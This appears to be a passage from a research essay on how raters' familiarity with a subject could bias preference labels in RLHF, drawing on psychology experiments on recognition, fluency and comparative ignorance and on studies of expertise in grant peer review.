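Training could also weaken any correlation between recognition and quality. Unlike German cities, which don't change to be recognized by students in Chicago, companies advertise to make their brands better known. Similarly, if raters reward familiar wording, RLHF will push a language model to use it in bad answers as well as good ones, making recognition a worse guide to quality.

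A developer could measure the recognition validity directly. Raters would mark which subjects or methods they recognize, and experts would judge the outputs. For pairs where a rater recognizes only one of the two, the developer would count how often the recognized output is better (R) and how often it is worse (W), as Goldstein and Gigerenzer did. A recognition validity near 50 percent would mean that favoring the recognized output is no better than guessing.

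Strictly speaking, the heuristic doesn't apply to the nurse, because it treats recognition as all or nothing and she has heard of both wound care and bridges. It fits better when one answer uses a method she has never come across.

### Knowing something bad about the familiar option

The nurse may also recognize a text's subject but notice that the text is bad. Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested a similar conflict with 21 students. They taught the students that nine of Germany's 30 largest cities have major-league soccer teams, that these cities are larger than the others in 78 percent of pairs, and that four well-known cities have no team. The students then compared some of those four with cities they had never heard of and judged which was larger. The soccer information favored the unknown city, because it might have a team. But the students chose the recognized city in 273 of 296 cases (92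 percent), even though Goldstein and Gigerenzer had selected the pairs so that the unknown city was larger in half of them.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer define the heuristic so that "no other information can reverse the choice determined by recognition", and they took this result as evidence that people use it that way. Newell and Fernandez objected that this analysis left out the pairs in which the recognized city did have a team. In their own experiments, people chose the recognized city more often when they knew it had a team than when they knew it had none, so they did use the information, but it rarely outweighed recognition. In later experiments by Pachur and colleagues, about 85 percent of choices followed recognition despite contrary information, yet about half of the participants also took other information into account.

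Consumer choice is closer to preference labeling than population estimates are, because it has no correct answer. *On the role of recognition in consumer choice* discusses two studies that paired known brands with unknown ones and varied what people knew about the known brand. In one, Oeusoonthornwattana and Shanks (2010) taught students good or bad facts about familiar companies, for example that an animal rights group had criticized Mars for funding animal tests. When the students then chose which of two products they would buy, they picked the familiar brand 72 percent of the time after learning good facts, 63 percent after learning none and 55 percent after learning bad ones. In a second experiment without prices, the figures were 67, 66 and 58 percent.

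The Bradley-Terry formula converts these percentages into score differences. In the first experiment, a reward model fitted to the choices would score the familiar brand 0.94 points higher after good news, 0.53 points higher without news and 0.20 points higher after bad news. Bad news cut the familiar brand's advantage by more than half but did not reverse it. If raters of AI outputs behave similarly, a familiar text keeps some of its lead when the rater finds a small fault.

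A serious fault might matter more than this bad news did. The news was mostly about ethics and health and concerned the manufacturer, not the quality of the chocolate, and some students said afterward that they hadn't found it truly negative. The familiar brands were also slightly more expensive in the first experiment, which probably made their advantage look smaller than it was.

People also differ a lot in whether they rely on recognition. According to *On the role of recognition in consumer choice*, researchers agree that the recognition heuristic describes some people in some circumstances, especially when a task gives them a reason to save effort. Labeling for pay could be such a task, particularly if raters earn more by working faster.

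### Ease as a sign of size or truth

When people recognize both options, they may still process one faster, and under the fluency heuristic they infer that this option has the higher value. Hertwig and colleagues (2008) tested this by timing how long people took to recognize the names of American cities, German companies, musicians, athletes and very rich people. People tended to recognize names faster when the associated populations, revenues, sales or fortunes were larger, although the relationship was weak for companies and musicians. People were good at telling which of two names they had recognized faster if the difference was more than a tenth of a second.

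When people recognized both names, they chose the one they recognized faster between two thirds and three quarters of the time, well below the 90 percent rate at which they chose the recognized city when they recognized only one. These choices don't prove that people relied on speed, because they usually know more about a name they recognize quickly, and that knowledge could lead them to the same choice. Hilbig and colleagues similarly objected to counting every choice that agrees with the recognition heuristic as a use of it.

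Experiments on judged truth avoid this problem by changing only how easy a statement is to process. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people true and false statements in colors that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read, whether or not it was true. A statement's color is unrelated to its truth, so people were making an error rather than sensibly using a clue.

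Repetition has a similar effect, called the truth effect, which Hasher and colleagues described in 1977. Chow, Hasher and colleagues found no effect of repetition on liking, but they cite the truth effect for plausible statements. The restriction to plausible statements matters because a rater won't find a claim plausible if she knows it is false. The nurse probably wouldn't believe a wrong instruction about dressing a wound after reading it five times, but she might believe a wrong claim about bridges.

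Repetition could be a particular problem for labels on AI outputs. If a language model makes the same plausible mistake in many answers, a rater who works through a large batch will see it repeatedly. Eventually, the mistake may seem truer to her than a correct statement she is reading for the first time. Collecting more labels from the same rater could then make the error worse, whereas under the noise model the error would average out.

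Ease of processing may also partly explain the mere exposure effect. Topolinski and colleagues (2014) showed advertisements for unfamiliar products in a cinema. Some of the audience ate popcorn, which disrupted silent pronunciation of the names. A week later, they showed no preference for the advertised products, while people who had been given only a sugar cube did. If that explanation is right, familiar terms might improve readers' judgments of a text mainly by making it easier to read. Readers would then mark down a text less for covering a new subject in plain language than for covering a known subject in unfamiliar jargon.

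### Liking, believing and judging quality

Raters in a labeling task may judge which output they like, which is true or which is better, and evidence about one kind of judgment doesn't necessarily apply to the others. Even Zajonc's experiments mixed kinds of judgment, since participants reported liking only for the photographs and guessed at the meanings of the words and characters.

One of the better tests of how familiarity affects judgments of quality used peanut butter. Decision Science News' *Recognition can be stronger than perception* describes experiments by Hoyer and Brown in which people tasted three unlabeled samples and picked the best one 59 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance, so they could taste the difference. But when one jar had a well-known label, people strongly tended to choose it, even if they had tasted the better peanut butter from a jar with an unknown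 label. Because they were choosing a product rather than grading it, some may have trusted the known brand for other reasons.

Essay grading is closer to what raters of AI outputs do. Graders give lower marks to essays in illegible handwriting, and Greifeneder and colleagues (2010) traced this to the difficulty of reading them, not to stereotypes about people with bad handwriting. AI outputs are all clearly typed, but they differ in sentence length, layout and technical vocabulary. The grading result suggests that these differences could affect judgments of quality even when raters aren't asked what they like. This evidence is indirect because the graders didn't have to compare an essay on a subject they knew with one on a subject they didn't.

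A rater can also feel that she understands a text when she doesn't. In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) consider how people read rules that a machine learning system has extracted from data, such as a rule for recognizing poisonous mushrooms. They warn that someone who finds a rule plausible may have misunderstood it. They apply findings from psychology to machine learning and call for experiments to check whether the findings hold there.

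It may also matter whether people are asked for the largest or the smallest item. In *Time to Decide?*, people saw three names and chose the one with the largest value. If they recognized only one name, they chose it 64 percent of the time. When asked for the smallest value instead, they chose it 32 percent of the time, close to the one-third expected by chance, although relying on recognition would have meant avoiding it. If they recognized two of the three names, they leaned toward the unknown one, choosing a recognized name 52 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent expected by chance. So they still used recognition when looking for the smallest value, but less consistently than when looking for the largest. A developer could test this with texts by asking half of the raters which output is worse. If the familiar text loses its advantage under that question, some of the advantage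 came from the wording of the task rather than the quality of the text.

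## What happens when people compare something they know well with something they know poorly?

The familiarity experiments mostly varied how often people had encountered something. Other psychologists have varied how much people know about each item in a comparison, which is closer to knowledge asymmetry. Their participants compared quiz players, armies and bets, so this evidence is also indirect, but it is the closest to a controlled test of the shrinkage model.

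### Better on easy tasks, worse on hard ones

People tend to rate themselves above average at easy things, such as using a computer mouse, and below average at hard ones, such as juggling. Moore and Small's explanation is that people know their own performance better than anyone else's, so their estimates of others stay closer to what they expected beforehand. This doesn't depend on vanity or modesty. For example, someone who got every answer right on a test will sensibly guess that others did slightly worse.

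In the first of three experiments, 255 people, mostly students, took a ten-question trivia quiz that was either easy or hard. Beforehand, they expected about the same score for themselves as for other people. After the easy quiz, they estimated their own score at 8.26 and other people's at 8.05. After the hard quiz, the estimates were 2.62 and 3.54. The true averages were 8.53 on the easy quiz and 1.39 on the hard one. The difference between the two quizzes in people's estimates of their own scores was therefore 79 percent of the true difference, compared with 63 percent for their estimates of other people's scores. In the shrinkage formula, these percentages correspond to ρ values of roughly 0.79 and 0.63, which are much closer together than the 0.9 and 0.3 assumed for the nurse. The effect size (η², roughly the share of variation that an effect explains) was 0.14.

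In their second experiment, Moore and Small used a task that, unlike a quiz, gives people very little idea of how well they did. They asked 251 students to guess the weights of ten people from photographs, to within 30 pounds in the easy version and 4 pounds in the hard one. About a third of the students then learned their own score, a third learned the average score of earlier participants, and a third received no feedback. Moore and Small measured how many points students placed themselves above average on the easy version or below average on the hard one. The result was 0.40 without feedback, 1.27 among students who knew only their own score, and −0.29 among those who knew only the others' average. Information about the less-known party therefore slightly reversed the usual effect (η² = 0.09).

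The reversal was incomplete. On the easy version, students who knew only the others' average still estimated their own score at 8.38 and the others' at 7.90, when shrinkage alone should have led them to rate themselves lower. Moore and Small think that people's wish to think well of themselves affects their estimates most when their own result is unclear.

### Two strangers and one answer sheet

The third experiment is the most relevant because a rater compares two texts, not herself with someone else. Moore and Small told 113 people about two real contestants who had taken the same quiz, again either easy or hard. Each participant read one contestant's description of what made them unique and saw one completed answer sheet, either that contestant's or the other's. Participants then estimated both contestants' scores and bet four dollars on who had won.

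Moore and Small drew the contestants at random, so neither was better on average. On the easy quiz, participants estimated a higher score for the contestant whose answers they had seen, by 0.66 points if that contestant had also written the paragraph and by 1.21 points if the other had. On the hard quiz, they estimated a lower score for the contestant whose answers they had seen, by 0.25 and 0.16 points respectively. Shrinkage predicts this pattern, which had an effect size of 0.11 for these estimates and 0.07 for the bets.

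The paragraph one contestant wrote made that contestant more familiar to participants but contained nothing useful about trivia. Participants still thought it was somewhat useful, but their estimates for its writer shrank no less than their estimates for the other contestant. Useful information reduced the shrinkage and familiarity alone did not, which is a reason to measure a rater's familiarity and expertise separately.

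The design also allows a test for a familiarity offset, meaning a fixed advantage for the better-known contestant, though Moore and Small don't describe it that way. With such an offset, people would favor that contestant on average across the two quizzes. Moore and Small found no significant effect of this kind in either the direct comparisons or the bets, although 113 people are too few to rule out a small one.

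The effect was much weaker on the hard quiz, for a reason that Moore and Small had not planned. The answer sheets were ungraded, so participants had to judge the answers themselves. They knew enough to do this on the easy quiz. On the hard quiz, most of them didn't know the largest moon of Saturn, for example, so they could read every answer without knowing how many were right. They rated their information as less useful and overestimated scores by 2.57 points on average. The nurse can likewise read the bridge text without being able to tell how much of it is right.

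### An acquaintance, a stranger and two armies

In *The rational side of egocentrism in social comparisons*, Kruger, Windschitl and colleagues (2008) asked 32 students to think of somebody from high school whom they knew well but neither loved nor hated, and to imagine that person in a trivia contest against the student in the next seat. The students rated how well they knew each person from 0 to 10, averaging 7.1 for the acquaintance and 0.2 for the neighbor.

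The students gave the acquaintance a 61.7 percent chance of winning in easy categories, such as fast food chains, and a 45.0 percent chance in hard ones, such as the history of Mesopotamia, though the second figure was not reliably below 50. They also rated how much each contestant knew about every category. For 27 of the 32 students, the rating of the acquaintance predicted the forecast more strongly than the rating of the neighbor did.

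Acquaintances and strangers differ in more than how much one knows about them, so Kruger and colleagues next controlled the information directly. They had 150 students play generals in an imaginary war. Each general saw ratings for ten features of their own army, such as its bombers or its food supply, and for either ten features of the enemy's army or only one. The armies were either both strong (rated 8 to 10) or both weak (rated 1 to 3). The ratings each general saw always had the same average for both armies.

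| Features of the enemy's army shown | Chance of winning, both armies strong | Chance of winning, both armies weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.6% | 54.2% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 56.8% |

Generals who knew one feature of the enemy army were 12 points more confident when both armies were strong than when both were weak. Among generals who knew ten, the difference disappeared, and a small gap in the other direction was not significant. Because the information was assigned at random, this is good evidence that the gap in knowledge caused the effect. It doesn't show that every preference for the better-known side comes from such a gap. Generals who knew one enemy feature gave themselves more than even odds when both armies were weak, which we wouldn't expect if they had only shrunk their estimate of the enemy toward an average army. Optimism about their own side could explain that, but this explanation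 wouldn't apply to raters, who have no side.

More knowledge did not always remove the effect. In another study, Kruger and colleagues asked 35 students to compare how often they and a typical student did various things. For common activities that others rarely see, such as checking the weather forecast, students placed themselves 1.23 points above the typical student on a scale from −4 to 4. For common activities that others can easily see, such as wearing jeans, they placed themselves only 0.65 points above. For rare activities, the rating was −0.91 whether or not others could see them.

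The wording of a question also matters. Students relied less on what they knew about the acquaintance when Kruger and colleagues asked about the neighbor's chance of beating the acquaintance, rather than the acquaintance's chance of beating the neighbor. The two questions are logically equivalent, and the students' knowledge was the same. People tend to give more weight to whichever side the question is about, which psychologists call focalism. Asking "Is the wound-care text better than the other one?" would add focalism to the effect of unequal knowledge, while "Which text is better?" names neither side.

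### Shrinking an estimate or giving it less weight

Moore and Small explain this pattern by proposing that people's estimate of the less-known side is itself closer to average. Kruger and colleagues instead propose what they call rational discounting, in which people may estimate both sides alike and then give the less reliable estimate less weight when they compare the two.

In the earlier example, both texts have quality 1, but under shrinkage the nurse values them at 0.9 and 0.3. Under discounting, she would score each text at 1 if asked about it separately, but would count them as only 0.9 and 0.3 when comparing them. She picks the wound-care text equally often either way, so we can't tell from her labels whether shrinkage or discounting occurred.

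Separate scores for the two items could help distinguish shrinkage from discounting. If a researcher subtracts one score from the other, the bias remains under shrinkage but disappears under discounting. Experiments have given mixed results. In Moore and Small's trivia quiz, difficulty had about as large an effect on the subtracted estimates (η² = 0.13) as on the direct comparison (0.14). With the acquaintance and the neighbor, Kruger and colleagues found a clear effect in the forecasts but no significant effect in the subtracted ratings. In the war game, the effect appeared in both the direct and subtracted measures.

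Moore and Small suspect that how much people discount the item they know less well depends on how clear the scale is. They calculated that people in the trivia quiz should have given their estimate of the other person about 80 percent of the weight they gave their estimate of themselves. People gave it 74 percent when they stated the difference in points, but only 39 percent when they placed themselves on a seven-step scale from "well below average" to "well above average". "Which response is better?" has no units, so labeling may be closer to the vague scale, where discounting is strong, though none of these experiments tested that. If it's true, asking the nurse to score each text before she compares them might remove part of the bias, but would leave the shrinkage in her scores.

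### How much extra weight is justified?

If a rater's estimate of one side is unreliable, relying more on the other is reasonable up to a point. Windschitl, Rose and colleagues, in *Are People Excessive or Judicious in Their Egocentrism?*, tried to find that point with a formula for a person's judged chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = w · s_A / (s_A + s_B) + (1 − w) · s_A / (s_A + K)

Here s_A is the person's estimate of their own score, s_B is their estimate of the opponent's, and K is a general standard for what counts as a high score. If w is 1, the person compares the two players. If w is 0, the person ignores the opponent and judges only whether their own score is high. With K at 3.5 and w at 0.5, two players who each expect 6 points for both sides will each put their own chance of winning at 57 percent. If they expect 2 points for both sides, each will say 43 percent. In both cases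 the estimates are inconsistent, because exactly one player wins and the two chances must add up to 100 percent.

Windschitl and colleagues ran three contests between pairs of students who were strangers, with 56, 58 and 60 participants. In the first, a trivia quiz, students had almost no idea where they had an advantage, and the correlation between the estimated and the true difference in scores was only 0.16. In the other two, students listed as many items as they could in categories such as planets or tool brands, and the correlation rose to 0.49. It reached 0.69 when opponents first told each other how good they expected to be in each category, and why. Students were less overconfident in easy categories when they had more insight into their opponent.

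Some of the students read a strongly worded warning not to neglect the opponent. The warning reduced the effect in the first two contests without removing it, but did not reduce it further in the third, where the opponents had already spoken. Windschitl and colleagues concluded that giving the better-known side some extra weight can help people predict which contests they will win, but that people generally give that side too much. The warning made people's average confidence more accurate but did not make them better at telling the contests they would win from those they would lose.

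A similar warning to raters might make the nurse favor good wound-care texts less, which could make her labels less biased on average. But it would not teach her anything about bridges, so she could still be no better at identifying which bridge texts are good.

### More reasons for, and more reasons against

People who know a subject well also have more to say on both sides of a question. In *Familiarity Bias and Belief Reversal in Relative Likelihood Judgment*, Fox and Levav asked Duke University students about games against a rival, the University of North Carolina. The students followed men's basketball closely and knew very little about fencing. Of those asked which Duke victory was more likely, 75 percent chose basketball. If beliefs were consistent, only about 25 percent of a similar group would say that North Carolina was more likely to win in basketball than in fencing, but 44 percent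 did.

Fox and Levav's explanation is that people can think of more reasons why Duke would win at basketball and also more reasons why it would lose. When asked which of two events is more likely, they compare the reasons for each and neglect the reasons against, whereas estimating a probability makes them consider both. Among visitors to a campus allergy clinic, 64 percent said that a Democrat was more likely to win the next American presidential election than Labour was to win the next British one. When other visitors gave a probability for each event, only 36 percent gave the Democrat the higher number.

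In another problem, Fox and Levav varied the amount of evidence instead of relying on what people already knew. Two employees were suspected of stealing a laptop. People were given three facts against the first employee and three in his favor, but six neutral facts about the second. When asked who was more likely to be guilty, 79 percent chose the first employee. When asked who was more likely to be innocent, 41 percent chose him, but only 21 percent would have done so if the answers to the two questions had been consistent.

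The nurse can probably find both more strengths and more faults in the wound-care text than in the bridge text. If she behaves like these participants, she will pick the wound-care text too often both when asked which text is more accurate and when asked which contains more mistakes. A developer could put each question to a different group of raters and check whether the two percentages for the wound-care text add up to more than 100. Asking which event was "less likely" did not help in Fox and Levav's studies, because people named the unfamiliar event about as often as answers to the "more likely" question would predict. A question about faults therefore has to make people look for different evidence.

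### An unfamiliar bet beside a familiar one

Economists have studied a related reluctance since Daniel Ellsberg described it in 1961. Many people would rather bet on a draw from a bag with 50 red and 50 black chips than from a bag with 100 chips in unknown proportions, even when they can choose the winning color. In 1995, Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed the comparative ignorance hypothesis, that this aversion comes from the comparison itself. They wrote that "the contrast makes the less familiar bet less attractive", or makes the familiar one more attractive. The hypothesis predicts a large difference in the bets' attractiveness when one person judges both (joint evaluation), and little or none when different people judge one bet each (separate evaluation).

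*Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon* (Arlo-Costa and Helzner, 2005) describes one of Fox and Tversky's main tests, in which 141 Stanford students said how much they would pay for a ticket that might win $100. Students who saw only the known bag offered $17.94 on average, and students who saw only the unknown bag offered $18.42. Students who saw both offered $24.34 for the known bag and $14.85 for the unknown one, so the comparison raised offers for the known bag more than it lowered offers for the unknown one. Fox and Tversky also used bets on the weather with people in Berkeley, who knew the climate of San Francisco much better than that of Istanbul. These bets are closer to the situation of a rater who knows one subject better than another.

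Later experiments support a weaker version of the hypothesis. Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, found that people still preferred the known bet when they evaluated the bets separately, though the price difference was larger when they evaluated them together. *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments* extended the question to market outcomes and found support for Fox and Tversky. But Dolan and Jones (2002), in *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, did not find support for the hypothesis when they tested 93 people on bets with chances of winning from very low to very high. Each person played one of the bets for real money.

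Arlo-Costa and Helzner found a large difference even in separate evaluation. They gave questionnaires to 97 Carnegie Mellon students in four groups and looked at the first bet each student priced, which had a prize of $55. The two groups that began with the known bag offered $15.33 and $13.65, while the two that began with the unknown bag offered $5.42 and $6.40. Students therefore valued the known bag at more than twice as much as the unknown one, a larger ratio than Fox and Tversky found in joint evaluation. Leaving out students with inconsistent answers hardly changed this. The groups were small, and whole class sections received the same questionnaire, so some of the gap could reflect differences between classes.

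Fox and Tversky anticipated such results, suggesting that someone who sees only the unknown bag may still think of a 50-50 bag and compare the two. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because almost any difference in separate evaluation could come from a private comparison. The safest reading is that seeing both options often increases the unfamiliar one's disadvantage, and that seeing the unfamiliar option alone doesn't reliably remove that disadvantage.

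### From quizzes and bets to texts

Pairwise labeling is a form of joint evaluation, because labelers judge two texts side by side. If comparative ignorance applies to texts, a nurse will rate a text about bridges lower when it appears next to one about wound care, even if she would have been content with it alone.

The bets and the quizzes suggest different kinds of bias. In the standard two-bag problem, both bags offer the same reasonable chance of winning, yet people pay less for the unknown one, which looks like a familiarity offset. But Dolan and Jones note that in earlier research people preferred known odds when the chance of winning was moderate or high, and slightly preferred unknown odds when it was low. Shrinkage combined with an offset would produce this asymmetry. The quizzes show shrinkage more clearly and give no consistent sign of an offset. When people compared two strangers,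 they favored the better-known one on the easy quiz more strongly than they favored the lesser-known one on the hard quiz. When they compared themselves with others, the effect was larger on the hard quiz.

People who bet also risk their own money, and they may avoid the unknown bag because they would feel foolish if they lost. A rater loses nothing when a bridge text turns out to be wrong, unless the developer checks her labels and pays her accordingly. So the price differences are a poor guide to the size of any offset in preference labels.

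The nurse also lacks a different kind of knowledge from the generals. In the war game, Kruger and colleagues could give the generals the information they lacked by showing them nine more ratings. The nurse already has the whole bridge text, and a longer one would not help her. She needs something like an engineer's notes on which claims are true, which would serve the same purpose as the answer key that participants lacked on the hard trivia quiz.

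The bias in labels could be smaller than the nurse's ρ values imply, because raters may use the text they know well as a clue to the other one. People in Moore and Small's first experiment used their own quiz scores this way. Each extra point they scored raised their estimate of their own score by 0.72 points and their estimate of the other person's by 0.36. A rater who knows that the same language model wrote both texts could likewise expect more of the bridge text after reading a good explanation of wound care. If the nurse raises her expectation of the bridge text by half of her 0.9-point estimate for the wound-care text, and nothing else changes, she will value a bridge text of quality 1 at about 0.62 instead of 0.3. She would then pick an equally good wound-care text 57 percent of the time instead of 64.6. The same habit would lead her to overrate a bad bridge text shown beside a good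 text on wounds.

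## Are experts kinder or harsher to work in their own field?

People in the quizzes and bets estimated a score or a chance of winning. Grant reviewers judge the quality of written work, as raters of AI outputs do, and some researchers have measured how close each proposal is to each reviewer's own field. This evidence is therefore more direct than the quiz experiments, but the reviewers were scientists who scored research proposals one at a time, not raters who compared two AI outputs.

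### Lower scores for closer work

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on diseases of the hormone system. The 142 reviewers were faculty at the school. About a third had published on these diseases, another third had not but had coauthored papers with someone who had, and the rest had done neither. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The proposals were anonymous, and the reviewers worked alone.

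Boudreau and colleagues measured the intellectual distance between each reviewer and proposal. A librarian labeled each proposal with about 12 terms from the standard vocabulary for indexing medical papers. The researchers counted how often each term applied to the reviewer's own publications, treated the two lists as vectors and calculated the angle between them. They then ranked all 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs from closest to most distant.

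Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. They compared scores from the same reviewer, adjusted for how other reviewers scored each proposal, and found that the most distant proposals got 0.86 points more than the closest ones. Scores rose steadily with distance, and nearly all reviewers tended to score more distant proposals higher.

This comparison resembles the nurse's situation because one person judges both a familiar and an unfamiliar item. We can roughly convert the result into pairwise choices. After allowing for differences between reviewers and between proposals, the scores still had a standard deviation of 1.7. If that remaining variation is random and normally distributed, a reviewer judging two equally good proposals, one from each end of the distance ranking, would score the unfamiliar one higher about 64 percent of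 the time.

However, all of these reviewers were accomplished medical researchers, so even the proposals furthest from their own research were much closer to it than bridges are to a nurse's work. Boudreau and colleagues caution that they did not study larger distances or compare experts with laypeople.

Reviewers in an ordinary grant program were also harsher on work closer to their own expertise. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) analyzed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications, two per application. Reviewers knew the applicant's name, scored each application from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and rated their own expertise on it. Scores were 0.84 points worse at the highest level of expertise in the data than at the lowest.

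This is weaker evidence because the organizers chose reviewers for their expertise and most reviewers read only one application. People who call themselves experts may simply be stricter about everything. Finding several flaws may also make a reviewer feel more expert. Boudreau and colleagues avoided both problems by assigning proposals at random and using reviewers' publications to measure their distance from each proposal.

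### Information, severity and interest

An expert may score a proposal differently from an outsider because of better information, greater severity or a personal interest in the outcome. Information helps an expert tell good work from bad, so it raises the scores of good proposals and lowers those of bad ones. Severity lowers the scores of both. Interest can raise or lower a score. A reviewer may want a neighboring project to succeed because it brings attention to their field, or to fail because it competes for the same money. In the shrinkage model, better information is a higher ρ, while severity and interest together make up the offset δ, which is negative if severity outweighs interest.

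Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more in a proposal than outsiders do, and that most of what outsiders miss is flaws. Outsiders can see what a proposal promises, but it may take a specialist to see that the method won't work. If so, the outsider makes the error, by assuming that a proposal has no flaws because none are visible. Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so they couldn't tell whether the experts were too harsh or the outsiders too kind.

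Experts would also give lower scores if reviewers weigh flaws more heavily than merits, because a reviewer who notices twice as many of both will end up with a lower score. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators scored 97 projects and could revise their scores after seeing other people's. The evaluators were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones.

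Rivalry is a less likely explanation for the medical school results. The reviewers didn't know whose work they were reading, and they were not especially hard on the proposals closest to their own field. Closeness also had no stronger effect on highly novel proposals, which would be more of a threat to a rival. Senior and junior reviewers reacted to closeness in much the same way. These tests are indirect, though, and could miss a mild rivalry that grew steadily with closeness.

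Boudreau and colleagues also reject the idea that distance only adds noise, because distance changed the average score and did not make scores more spread out. But shrinkage could also change the average if reviewers expected proposals to be better than they were, because outsiders' scores would stay closer to those high expectations. With the nurse's ρ values of 0.9 and 0.3, a gap of 0.86 points would arise if the average proposal were about 1.4 points worse than reviewers expected. To distinguish shrinkage from severity, a researcher would need an independent measure of quality to check whether experts are also harsher on the very best proposals.

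### Favor toward related applicants

The economist Danielle Li did have such a measure, and found that reviewers favored work related to their own. Li (2017), *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists discuss and score applications. An earlier version, Li (2013), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, describes the method in detail and covers almost 100,000 applications.

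Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so related applicants might do better because they are better scientists. Committees have permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. To control for applicant quality, Li compared applicants in the same meeting who had the same number of related reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones.

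She measured an application's quality by counting citations to papers the applicant published on the same topic soon after the review. This works for rejected applications too, because applicants for these large grants often propose research they have nearly finished.

In Li's model, a reviewer recommends an application if

expected quality > U − B

U is the value of spending the money elsewhere, and B is the reviewer's personal gain from seeing the application funded. Better information helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones, while a positive B lowers the funding threshold for both. Plotting the chance of funding against quality therefore distinguishes the two effects, because better information makes the line steeper and a positive B moves the whole line up.

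Li found that related reviewers brought both favoritism and better information. In the 2013 version, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would. Committees with related members also identified the better applications more reliably. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding closely related reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3 percent, so the benefit of their information slightly outweighed the harm from their favoritism.

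B is a net figure, because it includes anything that shifts scores regardless of quality. Related reviewers could have been harsher than others and still have favored related applicants overall, if their interest was stronger than their harshness. The NIH destroys individual scores after each meeting, so Li couldn't see whether the related reviewers themselves gave kinder scores. She inferred the favor from the committees' decisions.

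### Why do the studies disagree?

The studies may disagree partly because they define "close" differently. Boudreau and colleagues measured how close a reviewer was to the topic, while Li measured whether a reviewer had cited the applicant's work. A reviewer who has cited an applicant probably respects them, and may know things about their record that aren't in the application.

Seeing the applicant's name can't be the whole explanation, because Gallo and colleagues' reviewers saw it too and were still harsher on work closer to their own. But expertise had less effect on scores when the reviewer and applicant were senior. With a senior applicant, one standard deviation more expertise worsened a junior reviewer's score by 0.24 points and a senior reviewer's by 0.09. Gallo and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers may know more about applicants' earlier work and let it make up for weaknesses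 in the application, but they had no data on which reviewers and applicants knew each other.

Closeness to a topic doesn't always make reviewers harsher. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, studied 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. They used a language model to measure how similar each proposal was to a reviewer's past publications, and counted the closest quarter of matches as expert reviews. With scores sorted into fifths, where 1 was the best, experts averaged 2.85 and other reviewers 3.01, so experts were slightly kinder. But the foundation assigned proposals partly by expertise, so experts may have received different proposals from other reviewers.

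Franzoni and colleagues then checked how the funded projects turned out. When an expert's score was one fifth worse, the project received 63 percent fewer citations. Other reviewers' scores did not reliably predict citations. Scores from reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* were no more predictive, so general distinction did not make up for a lack of knowledge of the topic.

Experts' low scores were more accurate than other reviewers' low scores, but their top scores were less accurate, because they overrated many projects in their own field. This could mean that experts recognize real flaws and are too optimistic about work without obvious ones. Selection could also explain part of the pattern. Experts had more influence on funding, so a proposal that an expert overrated was more likely to get money, and only funded projects have results to check. Franzoni and colleagues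 correct for this statistically, but the correction assumes that a reviewer's workload affects which projects get funded and is otherwise unrelated to how well the projects do.

| Study | Measure of closeness | Random assignment | Names visible | Effect of closeness | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Terms shared with reviewer's papers | Yes | No | Lower scores | None |
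| Gallo and colleagues | Reviewer's own rating | No | Yes | Lower scores | None |
| Li | Reviewer had cited applicant | No | Yes | More funding | Later citations, funded or not |
| Franzoni and colleagues | Text similar to reviewer's papers | No | Yes | Slightly better scores | Later results, funded only |

Only two of the four studies, Li and Franzoni et al., could test whether experts are better informed, and both found that they are. The medical school experiment gives the most trustworthy estimate of the average effect of closeness because it used random assignment. None of the four studies measured severity and interest separately. A researcher could do that by hiding the names from a random half of the reviewers and checking the scores against later results.

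A newer trial randomly assigns proposals to reviewers and measures how accurately they predict impact. Franzoni (2025), in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, planned to compare reviewers' errors when a proposal matched their publications closely with their errors when it matched weakly. The plan called for at least 490 predictions. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026), in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, described the trial as running until mid-March 2026. Both descriptions were written before the trial had results.

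### What this would mean for the nurse

A nurse who labels AI outputs gains nothing when a wound-care text wins and has no applicant she might know, so her interest is probably small. That leaves information and severity. Suppose she has the same ρ values as before but takes half a point off every wound-care text for flaws she would overlook in a text about bridges. If both texts have a quality of 1, she values the wound-care text at 0.4 and the bridge text at 0.3, and picks the wound-care text 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent under shrinkage alone. If both have a quality of −1, she picks the wound-care text only 25 percent of the time. Across the two cases, she picks the bridge text more often.

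If raters compare two methods for the same drug calculation, a reward model could then learn to prefer the one they are worse at checking. This extrapolates from grant reviews, and half a point is only an illustration.

A proposal can be unfamiliar to one rater without being new to everyone. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of index terms had never appeared together in a published paper. Reviewers gave higher scores to proposals far from their own work but lower scores to the most novel fifth of proposals. The gap between the least and the most novel was about 2.7 points. The most novel proposals may have been worse, since novelty can't be assigned at random, but Boudreau and colleagues allowed for topic, length and the author's record. A text that combines ideas in a new way might therefore do badly with the same raters who are generous to an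 ordinary text from a field they don't know.
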